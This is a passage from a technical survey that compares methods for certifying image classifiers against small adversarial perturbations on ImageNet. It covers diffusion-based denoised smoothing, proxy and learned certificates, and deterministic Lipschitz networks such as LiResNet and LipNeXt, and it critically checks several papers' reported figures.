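$$f(x+\delta)=f_{\text{clf}}\bigl(\text{denoise}(x+\delta)\bigr).$$

The certificate covers the denoiser and classifier together as one base classifier, so it is valid even if the denoiser is unreliable. If the denoiser removes part of an object along with the noise, the correct class loses votes and the certified radius shrinks. PixelDP had earlier used a small autoencoder in front of Inception-v3 for a similar purpose.

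The team trained its own denoisers and left the classifiers unchanged. The combination certified 33% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, 14% at 1.0 and 6% at 1.5, far below the networks trained on noise. In 2021, Lee replaced the denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to recover photographs from noise, and certified 41%, 24% and 11% at the same radii.

### A diffusion model as the denoiser

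Carlini and colleagues repeated the idea with stronger models and without training anything. During its own training, a diffusion model receives images of the form

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. The timestep $t$ sets the amount of noise, and $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. Randomized smoothing produces $x+\sigma\varepsilon$, which has the photograph at full strength. Multiplying it by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ gives the diffusion format if the two noise terms match, which requires

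$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}.$$

The diffusion model also uses pixel values from −1 to 1. This range is twice as wide as the usual 0 to 1, so the noise level and the radius double. The table shows the conversion.

| σ on the 0-to-1 scale | σ on the −1-to-1 scale | $\alpha_t$ | Multiply the noisy image by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
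| 1.00 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.45 |

The base classifier then works as follows:

1. Find the timestep whose $\alpha_t$ matches σ. This needs doing only once.
2. Add the noise to the photograph and multiply the result by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$.
3. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean photograph.
4. Classify the estimate with an ordinary classifier.

CERTIFY repeats steps 2 to 4 thousands of times and counts the votes as usual.

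A diffusion model normally generates an image in hundreds of small steps. At each step, it estimates the clean image, mixes that estimate with the current noisy image, and continues from the result. Carlini and colleagues stop after the first estimate. This takes hundreds of times less computation, and they found that classifiers are also more accurate on the resulting images. They argue that the input to the first step contains all the available information about the photograph, and each further step adds fresh noise that can only destroy some of it. With many steps, the model also fills in the unclear areas. If it turns a blurred animal into a sharp picture of the wrong breed, the classifier will assign high confidence to the wrong class.

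Their diffusion model had 552 million parameters and had not received class labels. The classifier was BEiT-Large, a vision transformer with 305 million parameters and 88.6% accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs. Its developers had pre-trained it on ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 14 million images, so the system drew on roughly ten times as many photographs as the earlier methods. Carlini and colleagues certified 1,000 random test images with 10,000 noisy copies each:

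| Radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certified accuracy (%) | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Ordinary accuracy at the same σ (%) | 82.8 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 60.0 | 60.0 |

The 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 is 14 points above the previous best. Carlini and colleagues say their method beats earlier ones up to a radius of 2.0, but the results they collected support this only at 0.5 and 1.0. DRT was ahead at 1.5, with 39.8%, and at 2.0, with 30.4%. At 3.0, DRT led by ten points, although Carlini and colleagues put the gap to the best earlier method at seven.

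The smaller sample explains part of the shortfall at a radius of 3.0. With σ = 1.0 and 10,000 noisy copies, an image can be certified at this radius only if the classifier assigns no more than three copies to another class. With 100,000 copies, the limit is about 100, or ten in every 10,000. An image with a true error rate under noise of 0.05% would usually miss the radius with the smaller sample and reach it with the larger one.

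### How much of the gain came from the classifier

Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, ran the same method with a vision transformer that had 81.35% accuracy on clean photographs, seven points below the earlier classifier. Certified accuracy was 61.0% at a radius of 0.5, 41.4% at 1.0 and 21.2% at 2.0. This was about ten points lower than in the earlier experiment at 0.5 and thirteen points lower at 1.0. The two experiments used different test images, but sampling error is too small to explain these gaps.

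With the weaker classifier, the method was four points ahead of the best earlier result at 0.5 and three points behind it at 1.0. Most of the 14-point gain therefore seems to have come from BEiT. Being able to use BEiT is still an advantage of denoised smoothing, which lets a certified system benefit from better classifiers without retraining them on noise.

Two later methods use more computation on each noisy copy. DensePure (2022) runs several denoising steps, repeats this with different random draws, and takes a vote on the class. DiffSmooth (2023), by Jiawei Zhang and colleagues, denoises once, adds a little new noise to several copies of the denoised image, and takes a vote among the classifier's answers. The extra copies go through only the classifier, which takes much less computation than the diffusion model.

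Lei and colleagues re-ran DensePure and DiffSmooth with a classifier of the same size. DensePure with five votes certified 64.6% of images at a radius of 0.5, up from 61.0% for single-step denoising, but it did worse at every radius from 1.0 to 2.5. It also took 52 minutes per image instead of four. Without voting, its extra denoising steps reduced certified accuracy at every positive radius, which fits the argument for stopping after the first estimate. DiffSmooth with fifteen votes certified 62.2% of images at 0.5 and 21.6% at 2.0, and took five and a half minutes per image.

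### One network for denoising and classifying

Lei and colleagues then trained a single network, rRCM, that classifies noisy images directly but learns from them in the way a diffusion model does. In pre-training, they add the same noise vector to a photograph at two slightly different strengths. The network turns each noisy image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and should give the two copies similar representations. For photograph $i$ in a batch, the loss is

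$$-\ln\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(u_i\cdot v_j/\tau)},$$

where $u_i$ is the representation of the noisier copy, $v_i$ is that of the less noisy copy, and both have length 1. The constant $\tau$ is 0.2. The loss is low when $u_i$ is close to its own partner and far from the partners of the other photographs.

The pairs cover successive noise levels, from almost pure noise down to the clean photograph, so the network only has to match images that differ slightly. On CIFAR-10, matching noisy copies directly to the clean image worked less well, especially at high noise. A second loss matches two differently cropped and recoloured versions of each clean photograph, which stops the network from learning uninformative representations. Fine-tuning then trains the network to predict class labels at a chosen σ, with the consistency penalty of Jeong and Shin and a term that rewards confident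 predictions.

All of this uses only ImageNet's training photographs. Pre-training takes 600,000 steps of 4,096 photographs each, or about 1,900 passes over the training set.

The results below are for networks with 90 million and 177 million parameters. "Diffusion" is the re-run of Carlini and colleagues' method with the 81.35% classifier.

| System | Samples | Time per image | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
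| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diffusion | 10,000 | 3 min 52 s | 61.0 | 41.4 | 28.0 | 21.2 | 17.2 |
| rRCM, smaller | 10,000 | 6 s | 62.6 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 27.0 | 22.0 |
| rRCM, smaller | 100,000 | 53 s | 63.0 | 45.6 | 34.8 | 28.0 | 22.6 |
| rRCM, larger | 100,000 | 1 min 41 s | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 | 25.0 |

The abstract claims an average gain of 5.3% over diffusion-based methods, up to 11.6% at larger radii, with 85 times less computation for inference. These accuracy figures don't follow from the table. Over the five radii, the larger network gains 8.8 points on average and at most 12.0, while the smaller one with 100,000 samples gains 5.0 on average and at most 6.8. The claim that rRCM leads at all radii also has an exception. At radius 0.5, DensePure reaches 64.6% and rRCM 64.0%, a difference of three images out of 500.

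The factor of 85 matches the average of three speed-ups for the smaller network with 10,000 samples. That network was 39 times faster than the diffusion method, 171 times faster than DensePure and 47 times faster than *DiffSmooth*, with the last two in the settings that need the least computation. The largest accuracy gains came from a different setup, the larger network with 100,000 samples, which took a little under half as long as the diffusion method with 10,000 samples.

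A more detailed set of results shows what happens when the noise in fine-tuning differs from the noise in certification. These are certified accuracies for the larger network:

| Fine-tuned at | σ = 0.25, radius 0.5 | σ = 0.5, radius 1.0 | σ = 1.0, radius 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| σ = 0.25 | 64.0 | 43.0 | 20.2 |
| σ = 0.50 | 61.2 | 51.2 | 26.6 |
| σ = 1.00 | 60.4 | 48.6 | 32.6 |

Matching the two levels gives the best result in every column, as Cohen and colleagues found, and too little training noise again hurts more than too much. But the network fine-tuned at σ = 1.0 loses less than four points at the lower levels, so it could replace three separate networks in a system that chooses between noise levels, such as Dual Randomized Smoothing.

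### The ImageNet results side by side

Each row of the table gives the highest certified accuracy at each radius across the usual three noise levels. "Extra data" means training images from outside the standard ImageNet training set.

| Method | Year | Base model | Extra data | Samples | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohen and colleagues | 2019 | ResNet-50 | no | 100,000 | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
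| Adversarial training | 2019 | ResNet-50 | no | 100,000 | 56 | 43 | 27 | 20 |
| Consistency | 2020 | ResNet-50 | no | 100,000 | 50 | 44 | 24 | 17 |
| MACER | 2020 | ResNet-50 | no | 100,000 | 57 | 43 | 25 | 14 |
| Boosting | 2021 | ensemble | no | 100,000 | 57.0 | 44.6 | 28.6 | 21.2 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 2022 | diffusion model and BEiT-Large | yes | 10,000 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Same method, re-run | 2025 | diffusion model and smaller transformer | not stated | 10,000 | 61.0 | 41.4 | 21.2 | not given |
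| rRCM, smaller | 2025 | transformer, 90 million parameters | no | 10,000 | 62.6 | 45.2 | 27.0 | not given |
| rRCM, larger | 2025 | transformer, 177 million parameters | no | 100,000 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 32.6 | not given |

The first four rows are directly comparable because they use the same type of network, data and number of samples. Boosting differs from them partly because it runs several networks, which takes longer. Lei and colleagues put certification at four minutes per image for the ensemble and 80 seconds for a single network. The re-run and the smaller rRCM can be compared fairly because they use the same number of samples and classifiers of the same size, although the re-run also needs a large diffusion model. The system that reached 71.1% has far more parameters and training data than any other in the table.

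The number of samples matters little up to a radius of 2.0. Using ten times as many samples raised the smaller rRCM network's certified accuracy by 0.4 points at a radius of 0.5 and by 1.0 point at a radius of 2.0. Most figures come from 500 test images, so gaps of one or two points, such as those between adversarial training, MACER and Boosting at a radius of 0.5, are within sampling error.

No method is best at every radius. The 2022 diffusion system has the highest certified accuracy at radii 0.5 and 1.0, the larger rRCM network at 2.0, and DRT at 3.0. The 2026 papers on smoothing focus on computation, and their sampling baselines are below the diffusion system's 71.1% at 0.5. UCAN, a 2025 method with asymmetric noise, is the best in Lin and colleagues' comparison, certifying 58.9% at 0.5 and 50.1% at 1.0 with σ = 0.5.

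### Fewer samples with the same guarantee

The safest way to reduce computation is to stop sampling early. The Clopper–Pearson interval is valid only for a number of samples chosen in advance, so a system cannot keep checking the votes and stop when the result is favourable. Václav Voráček (2024) made this possible by using confidence sequences, which are valid at all sample sizes simultaneously. In Lin and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, his method took 24.9 seconds per image instead of 123.5, with practically unchanged certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 (45.6% compared with 45.4%). Each certificate still applies to its own image, with a small chance of error that the user sets.

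### Proxy certificates

Reducing computation further requires a weaker guarantee. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the vote count with the network's confidence on a single noisy copy of the image. If that confidence exceeds a threshold λ, the system approves the prediction as robust.

The threshold comes from 200 to 500 unlabelled images. The system runs the full certificate on each of them once and notes which images fail. It then sets λ so that the confidence test would rarely approve one of those failures. "Rarely" has to allow for an attacker, who can move the image to raise its chance of approval. The smoothing bound limits that increase. For a final error rate of $\alpha$ at radius $r$, the rate on the clean calibration images must be at most

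$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

With α = 5% and σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% at a radius of 0.14, 0.4% at 0.5 and 0.08% at 0.75. The method also counts one imaginary failure as a safety margin. With 500 calibration images, that failure alone is 0.2%, which exceeds the 0.08% at 0.75, so the method cannot approve anything at that radius. Zargarbashi and colleagues report no results for the basic method there. Calibrating with 20,000 noisy copies per image takes more computation but makes that radius reachable.

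They tested it on ImageNet with Cohen and colleagues' ResNet-50 at σ = 0.5:

| Radius | Full certificate, 2,000 samples | Proxy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.14 | 56.1 | 48.5 |
| 0.25 | 53.6 | 41.7 |
| 0.50 | 47.6 | 28.0 |

The proxy replaces 1,950 runs of the network with one, but the system still needs 50 runs to choose the label, so the total falls from 2,000 to 51, a 39-fold reduction. If the system runs the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image, it approves as many images as the full certificate does at a radius of 0.14, but the reduction is only 2.4-fold.

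The guarantee is an average over future images, and it allows the system to approve a prediction that an attack has changed on up to 5% of all inputs. At a radius of 0.14, the proxy approves 56% of images, so up to one approval in eleven could be false, though the measured error rate was 2.3% of inputs. Errors may also concentrate in particular classes, where Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the rate can exceed 5%. Such a guarantee may be acceptable for monitoring a large stream of images, but it is poorly suited to a system in which an attacker can choose which image to target.

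### Learned vote counts

In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) train a second network to predict the vote shares from the image without noise. They run the base classifier on 10,000 noisy copies of every training image and use the vote shares as training targets. They then use a separate calibration set to measure how far the second network tends to overestimate the top class's share, and subtract a fixed correction $c$ from every prediction. If the predicted share is $q_A$, the radius is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(q_A-c)$. For example, an 8-point correction to a prediction of 95% reduces the radius from 1.64σ to 1.13σ.

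They did not test the method on ImageNet. Their largest dataset was Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and small images. There, one run of the second network certified 27.4% of images with a positive radius, compared with 28.0% for 10,000 noisy runs. The method saves computation only after about 50,000 certificates on CIFAR-10 and 100,000 on Tiny ImageNet. These are roughly the sizes of the training sets, because preparing each training image takes as much computation as one ordinary certificate. On ImageNet, the method would therefore start to save computation after about 1.3 million certificates.

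The main results also use a 25% failure rate, compared with Cohen and colleagues' 0.1% per image. Stricter settings shrink the radii. A more serious limitation is that the calibration assumes new images come from the same source as the calibration images. Attacked images do not, and an attacker could try to make the second network overestimate the vote share. The guarantee is therefore more useful for estimating the robustness of clean images than for checking images that someone may have altered.

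### The Laplace-bridged method

Lin and colleagues replace most of the runs of the network with a calculation:

1. Run the network once on the clean image and compute how each of its internal features changes with each pixel.
2. Treat the network as linear around the image. Gaussian noise on the pixels then becomes Gaussian noise on the class scores.
3. Approximate the resulting class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1.
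4. Draw 100,000 lists from this distribution, count how often the predicted class comes first, and put the Clopper–Pearson limit into the usual radius formula.

On ImageNet, this took 10.8 seconds per image instead of 123.5. On a Raspberry Pi, one CIFAR-10 network took 1.4 seconds instead of 691. Lin and colleagues also report certified accuracy of 67.0% at radius 0, 58.2% at 0.5 and 46.5% at 1.0 for a vision transformer that had never been trained on noise.

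They describe these as formal guarantees, but the confidence limit accounts only for the random draws in step 4. It bounds how often the class comes first in the Dirichlet distribution, which may differ from its share of the real network's votes. Their theorem bounds the error of step 3 when the class scores vary little, up to a constant that they do not calculate, but it does not bound the error of step 2. Treating a network as linear is reasonable for tiny changes, but at σ = 0.5 a noisy copy of a 224×224 photograph is about 194 units from the original.

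In their own comparison, ordinary sampling at σ = 0.5 certified the correct class on 0.4% of the images at radius 0 for a network trained without noise. A sample of 100,000 votes measures a class's share to within about half a percentage point, so on nearly all the other images the correct class did not have a clear majority. A certified accuracy of 67.0% therefore cannot be right for that smoothed classifier.

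The figures cannot be certified accuracies for the network without smoothing either. Carlini and colleagues note that attacks of size 0.5 often reduce modern classifiers to almost zero accuracy, but a valid certificate of 58.2% at that radius would guarantee at least 58.2% accuracy under any such attack. The method may be useful as a quick estimate of how a network responds to noise, but its percentages do not belong in the same table as certified accuracies.

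## Certificates without sampling reach ImageNet (2023 to 2026)

Smoothing certifies a photograph by running a network on thousands of noisy copies. Since January 2023, researchers have also been able to certify full-resolution ImageNet photographs by running a network once, on the clean image, and measuring the gap between its two highest scores. This requires a proven bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the scores can change as the image changes. In 2018, the available bounds were far too loose for deep networks. The later methods use networks designed to make the constant easy to bound.

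### The margin certificate

Suppose a network is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that if the image moves by a distance $r$, the whole list of class scores moves by at most $r$. Let $a$ be the change in the winner's score and $b$ the change in a rival's. Then $a^2+b^2\le r^2$, and the winner's lead shrinks by $b-a$. The attacker does best by splitting the movement equally, with $b=-a=r/\sqrt2$, which cuts the lead by $\sqrt2\,r$. If the lead over the runner-up is $m$, no perturbation shorter than

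$$R=\frac{m}{\sqrt2}$$

can change the answer. For a network with Lipschitz constant $L$, the radius is $m/(\sqrt2\,L)$. The earlier rule of $m/(2K)$ assumed a separate limit $K$ on each score, so both could move the full distance at once. Here they share one limit, and the radius is 41% larger.

For example, suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives "tabby cat" a score of 2.9, "lynx" 2.5 and every other class less. The lead is 0.4, so the certified radius is 0.28. These networks are usually tested at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), which requires a lead of 0.20, so this prediction passes. A radius of 1.0 would require a lead of 1.41.

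A network can easily be made 1-Lipschitz by dividing all its scores by its Lipschitz constant. This leaves every prediction unchanged, but it also shrinks the leads, so the radii stay the same. It is harder to train a network to have large leads while its constant stays at 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary residual network had a lead of 10.2, which vanished within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded network certified a radius of about 0.24.

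### LiResNet's linear blocks

*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) introduced LiResNet, a residual network with a much tighter Lipschitz bound. An ordinary residual block computes $x+g(x)$, where $g$ is a small network of two or three layers. If $g$ has Lipschitz constant $K_g$, the usual bound for the block is $1+K_g$. The block reaches this bound only if the change in $g(x)$ points in the same direction as the change in $x$. In thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. With $K_g=1$ and perpendicular changes, the block stretches distances by $\sqrt2$, while the bound is 2. Over twelve such blocks, the stretch is 64 and the bound is 4,096, so the certified radius would be 64 times too small.

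LiResNet replaces $g$ with a single convolution $W$ and no nonlinear function, so the block becomes

$$x+Wx=(I+W)x.$$

This is one linear operation, and its constant is the largest singular value of $I+W$. If $W=-0.5I$, for instance, the block halves every distance, so its true constant is 0.5, but the old bound would give 1.5. LiResNet estimates the constant with the power method, which repeatedly applies the operation and its transpose to a vector until the vector lines up with the direction of greatest stretch.

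The nonlinearity comes from MinMax, a function applied between the blocks that sorts values in pairs. For example, it turns (3, 5) into (5, 3). Sorting never increases the distance between two inputs, and unlike a ReLU, it keeps negative values.

Since each block amounts to a single convolution, the skip connection might seem pointless, but it makes deep networks much easier to train. Hu and colleagues trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with the same loss and the same width. These are the certified accuracies at 36/255, in per cent:

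| Blocks | Plain convolutions | Ordinary residual blocks | Linear residual blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 64.0 | 60.3 | 65.5 |
| 12 | 59.2 | 60.0 | 66.3 |
| 18 | training failed | 60.1 | 66.6 |

### The EMMA loss

LiResNet builds on GloRo, a 2021 training method by Klas Leino and colleagues. GloRo adds an artificial class to the network's output and gives it the highest score that any competing class could reach under an attack of the target size. The network certifies an image only when its top real class scores higher than the artificial one. Training this way mostly lowers the score of the closest competing class, and another class may then become the closest. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the closest competing class changed between successive passes for more than 30% of the training images early in training, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10.

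EMMA (Efficient Margin Maximization) pushes down all the wrong classes at once. It gives each of them a head start in the classification loss:

$$\ell=-\ln\frac{\exp(f_y)}{\sum_i\exp(f_i+\tilde\epsilon_i K_{yi})}.$$

Here $f_y$ is the correct class's score, and $K_{yi}$ is the most that its lead over class $i$ can change per unit of distance. The number $\tilde\epsilon_i$ is the radius already certified against class $i$, but never less than zero or more than the target $\epsilon$. The correct class gets no head start. Suppose the correct class scores 3.0, the target radius is 1.0 and every $K_{yi}$ is $\sqrt2$:

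| Wrong class | Score | Head start | Score used in the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.41 | 2.41 |

Class A is already ahead, so the training objective is only to get the classification right. Class B is behind, but not by enough for the target radius, and its head start creates a tie that training is then meant to break. Class C is behind by enough, so it has less influence. Hu and colleagues found that giving every class the full head start from the beginning worked less well. EMMA itself raised LiResNet's certified accuracy by only 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and a little over a point on Tiny ImageNet.

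### How new was the ImageNet result?

On ImageNet at 224×224 pixels, a LiResNet with 86 million parameters had 45.6% accuracy on clean images and 35.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. Certifying all 50,000 validation images took less than a minute.

Hu and colleagues claim the first fast deterministic guarantees on ImageNet. In places they drop "fast", which makes the claim too broad. Gowal and colleagues' interval network already had deterministic certificates in 2018, although on 64×64 images and for ℓ∞ attacks. In 2020 and 2021, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi also published deterministic ImageNet certificates, against altered patches and ℓ1 attacks. They removed the randomness from smoothing by running the classifier on every altered copy in a fixed set.

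The claim holds for certifying full-resolution images against ℓ2 attacks in a single pass. Cohen and colleagues' 2019 statement that only smoothing was feasible on full-resolution ImageNet was a fair description of ℓ2 certificates until LiResNet appeared in January 2023.

LiResNet did much worse at larger radii. A smaller version trained for a radius of 1.0 had 18.8% clean accuracy and 14.2% certified accuracy. The number of classes was part of the difficulty. When Hu and colleagues increased the number of ImageNet classes from 100 to all 1,000 at this radius, both clean and certified accuracy fell by about 30 points. A LiResNet trained without regard to robustness lost only about 10 points.

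### Orthogonal layers

A matrix is orthogonal if it preserves the length of every vector, as a rotation or a reflection does. A stack of orthogonal layers has a constant of exactly 1, so multiplying the layers' constants doesn't overestimate it. The difficulty is keeping the weights orthogonal during training.

*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) added orthogonal dense layers to the end of LiResNet and trained the network partly on images from a diffusion model. On ImageNet this gave 49.0% clean accuracy and 38.3% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. Hu, Leino and colleagues acknowledge a "noticeable" gap between Lipschitz methods and smoothing, but argue that nobody has shown that it is a fundamental limit of deterministic certificates.

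In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) compute each weight matrix from a smaller, unconstrained matrix $V$:

$$W=I-2V(V^TV)^{-1}V^T.$$

This reverses the part of the input that lies in the directions covered by $V$ and leaves the rest alone, so lengths don't change. Several earlier methods reached orthogonality through repeated approximation, and stopping too early could leave a layer that stretched distances and invalidated the certificate. The reflection formula avoids this problem, but applying it to convolutions requires a Fourier transform and arithmetic with complex numbers. The resulting network, BRONet, certified 37.6% of ImageNet images at 36/255, or 40.7% when also trained on generated images.

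### LipNeXt

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, ICLR 2026) removed both the convolutions and the formula that turns free parameters into orthogonal ones. Its largest network has two billion parameters.

The orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, inside the space of all matrices. An ordinary training step adds a correction to every entry and leaves the surface, much as walking in a straight line from a point on a globe would take you off the globe. LipNeXt instead turns the correction into a small rotation and multiplies the weights by it:

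$$X\leftarrow X\exp(A),\qquad A^T=-A.$$

The exponential of such a matrix $A$ is always orthogonal, so the product is too. Computing the exponential exactly is slow, but the steps in training are small, so the first three terms of its series, $I+A+\tfrac12A^2$, are usually enough. For a rotation in a single plane, at the largest step size for which LipNeXt uses these three terms, each update stretches lengths by about 0.00002%. These errors accumulate, so LipNeXt replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass over the training images.

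The network also has to combine information from neighbouring pixels, normally the job of a convolution. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on one channel, with opposite edges of the image joined, preserves all distances only if it has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. It then does nothing except shift the picture and perhaps reverse its sign. Any other convolution either stretches some differences or shrinks them. For example, averaging neighbouring pixels turns a pattern of alternating +1 and −1 into zeros. LipNeXt therefore uses plain shifts and leaves all the learning to the orthogonal matrices. Each block works as follows:

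1. Add a learned value at each position, so that the network can tell where in the image it is.
2. Multiply the channels at each position by an orthogonal matrix $R$.
3. Shift a sixteenth of the channels by one position in each of the four directions, and leave the other three quarters in place.
4. Multiply by the transpose of $R$ and then by a second orthogonal matrix, and add constants.
5. Take the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

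None of these steps can increase the distance between two images. Adding the same values to both images doesn't change the distance, the matrices and shifts preserve it, and taking absolute values never moves two numbers further apart. The whole network is therefore 1-Lipschitz, whatever its depth.

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at 36/255 rose from 53.6% without any shifts to 73.2% with the standard shifts. Shifting all the channels gave 67.4%, possibly because the network then lost information about original positions.

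### Deterministic results on ImageNet

The table gives clean and certified accuracy in per cent. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt for each radius, so its figures at the two radii come from different networks.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1.0 | Certified at 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
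| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| LiResNet with dense layers | 83 million | yes | 49.0 | 38.3 | not given | not given |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | not given | not given |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | not given | not given |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

(The first row follows the LipNeXt paper. The original LiResNet paper gives 86 million parameters for the network with the 36/255 results.)

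The LipNeXt abstract reports a gain of up to 8% at a radius of 1.0. This is an 8.2-point lead over LiResNet, which is about forty times smaller and is the only earlier network in the paper's comparison with a result at that radius. At a radius of 36/255, the claimed gain is 3%, but BRONet with generated images scores within half a point of the larger LipNeXt and slightly above the smaller one. LipNeXt's more convincing gain is in clean accuracy, which more than doubled at a radius of 1.0.

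Earlier Lipschitz networks had stopped improving as they grew, but LipNeXt improved as it got wider. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, quadrupling its width raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 22.9% to 30.0%, or by 1.6 to 2.0 points each time the number of parameters doubled. Going from 32 layers to 128 at a fixed width added less than a point. Even the one-billion-parameter network took only 8.9 minutes for each pass over ImageNet on eight H100 graphics cards, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet, partly because LipNeXt can train with 16-bit numbers.

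As of October 2026, LipNeXt appears to have the best deterministic results for ℓ2 attacks on ImageNet. Brau and colleagues discuss no later ImageNet classifier of this kind in their tutorial from that month.

### Accuracy compared with smoothing

At a radius of 1.0, the results line up directly:

| System | Certified | Clean | Runs per certificate | Parameters | Training images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
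| LipNeXt | 22.4 | 41.0 | 1 | 2 billion | ImageNet |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 37 | 57 | 100,000 | about 25 million | ImageNet |
| rRCM, larger | 51.2 | not given | 100,000 | 177 million | ImageNet |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 54.3 | 77.1 | 10,000 | 857 million | ImageNet and ImageNet-21k |

Smoothing is far ahead. With the same training photographs and less than a tenth of the parameters, rRCM certifies almost 29 points more than LipNeXt. Even the 2019 ResNet-50 certifies nearly 15 points more. On the full 1,000 classes, doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points. If that rate continued, LipNeXt would need eleven more doublings, to about four trillion parameters, to match the ResNet-50.

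Papers on smoothing rarely report certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), but certified accuracy at 0.5 is a lower bound on it. At 36/255, Cohen and colleagues' σ = 0.25 classifier therefore certifies at least 49% of images and Carlini and colleagues' diffusion system at least 71.1%, compared with 41.2% for LipNeXt. Zargarbashi and colleagues measured 56.1% at 0.14 for the 2019 ResNet-50 with σ = 0.5. Clean accuracy is also higher with smoothing, at 67% for Cohen and colleagues' σ = 0.25 classifier and 82.8% for the diffusion system, compared with 57.0% for LipNeXt.

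One likely reason is that smoothing places no restrictions on the base classifier, so it can use a vision transformer, while a Lipschitz network has to control its Lipschitz constant in every layer. Standard attention, the central operation in a transformer, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Hu and colleagues tried replacements for it on CIFAR-10, and the best one certified 63.3% of images at a radius of 36/255, compared with 66.9% for LiResNet.

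### Speed and the chance of error

Lipschitz networks certify images much faster than smoothed classifiers. LiResNet certifies the whole validation set in a minute on a machine with eight graphics cards, or about a thousandth of a second per image. The smaller rRCM network, one of the fastest smoothed classifiers, needs 6 seconds per image with 10,000 noisy copies, or about three and a half days for the full set. Hu and colleagues don't give a certification time for LipNeXt, but it too needs only one run per image. A camera system that had to certify every frame could use a Lipschitz network, but sampling thousands of noisy copies per frame would be far too slow.

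Because these certificates take little compute, they can be evaluated on all 50,000 images instead of the usual 500, which reduces the standard error from about two percentage points to about 0.2.

Deterministic certificates also avoid smoothing's usual 0.1% chance of error per image, which Hu and colleagues consider too high for security-critical uses. This seems a weaker argument than the one about speed, because the error rate is easy to reduce. When the vote is unanimous, the number of samples needed grows only logarithmically as the permitted error rate falls, not exponentially as the LiResNet paper states. Going from one error in a thousand to one in a billion then takes 300,000 samples instead of 100,000 for the same radius.

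A deterministic certificate can still be wrong if the software miscalculates the Lipschitz constant. The power method approaches the true constant from below, so stopping it early underestimates the constant and overstates the radius. An underestimate of 1% in each of fifteen layers would inflate the radius by 16%. Brau and colleagues report that J. Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in GloRo's reference code. In one demonstration, the flawed code certified 98.42% of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, even though adversarial examples within that distance were common.

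LipNeXt avoids the power method, but Brau and colleagues warn that its low-precision arithmetic can also make the Lipschitz constant invalid. For networks that must estimate their constants, they recommend Gram iteration, which approaches the true value from above. Stopping it early makes the certified radius smaller than necessary, but still valid.
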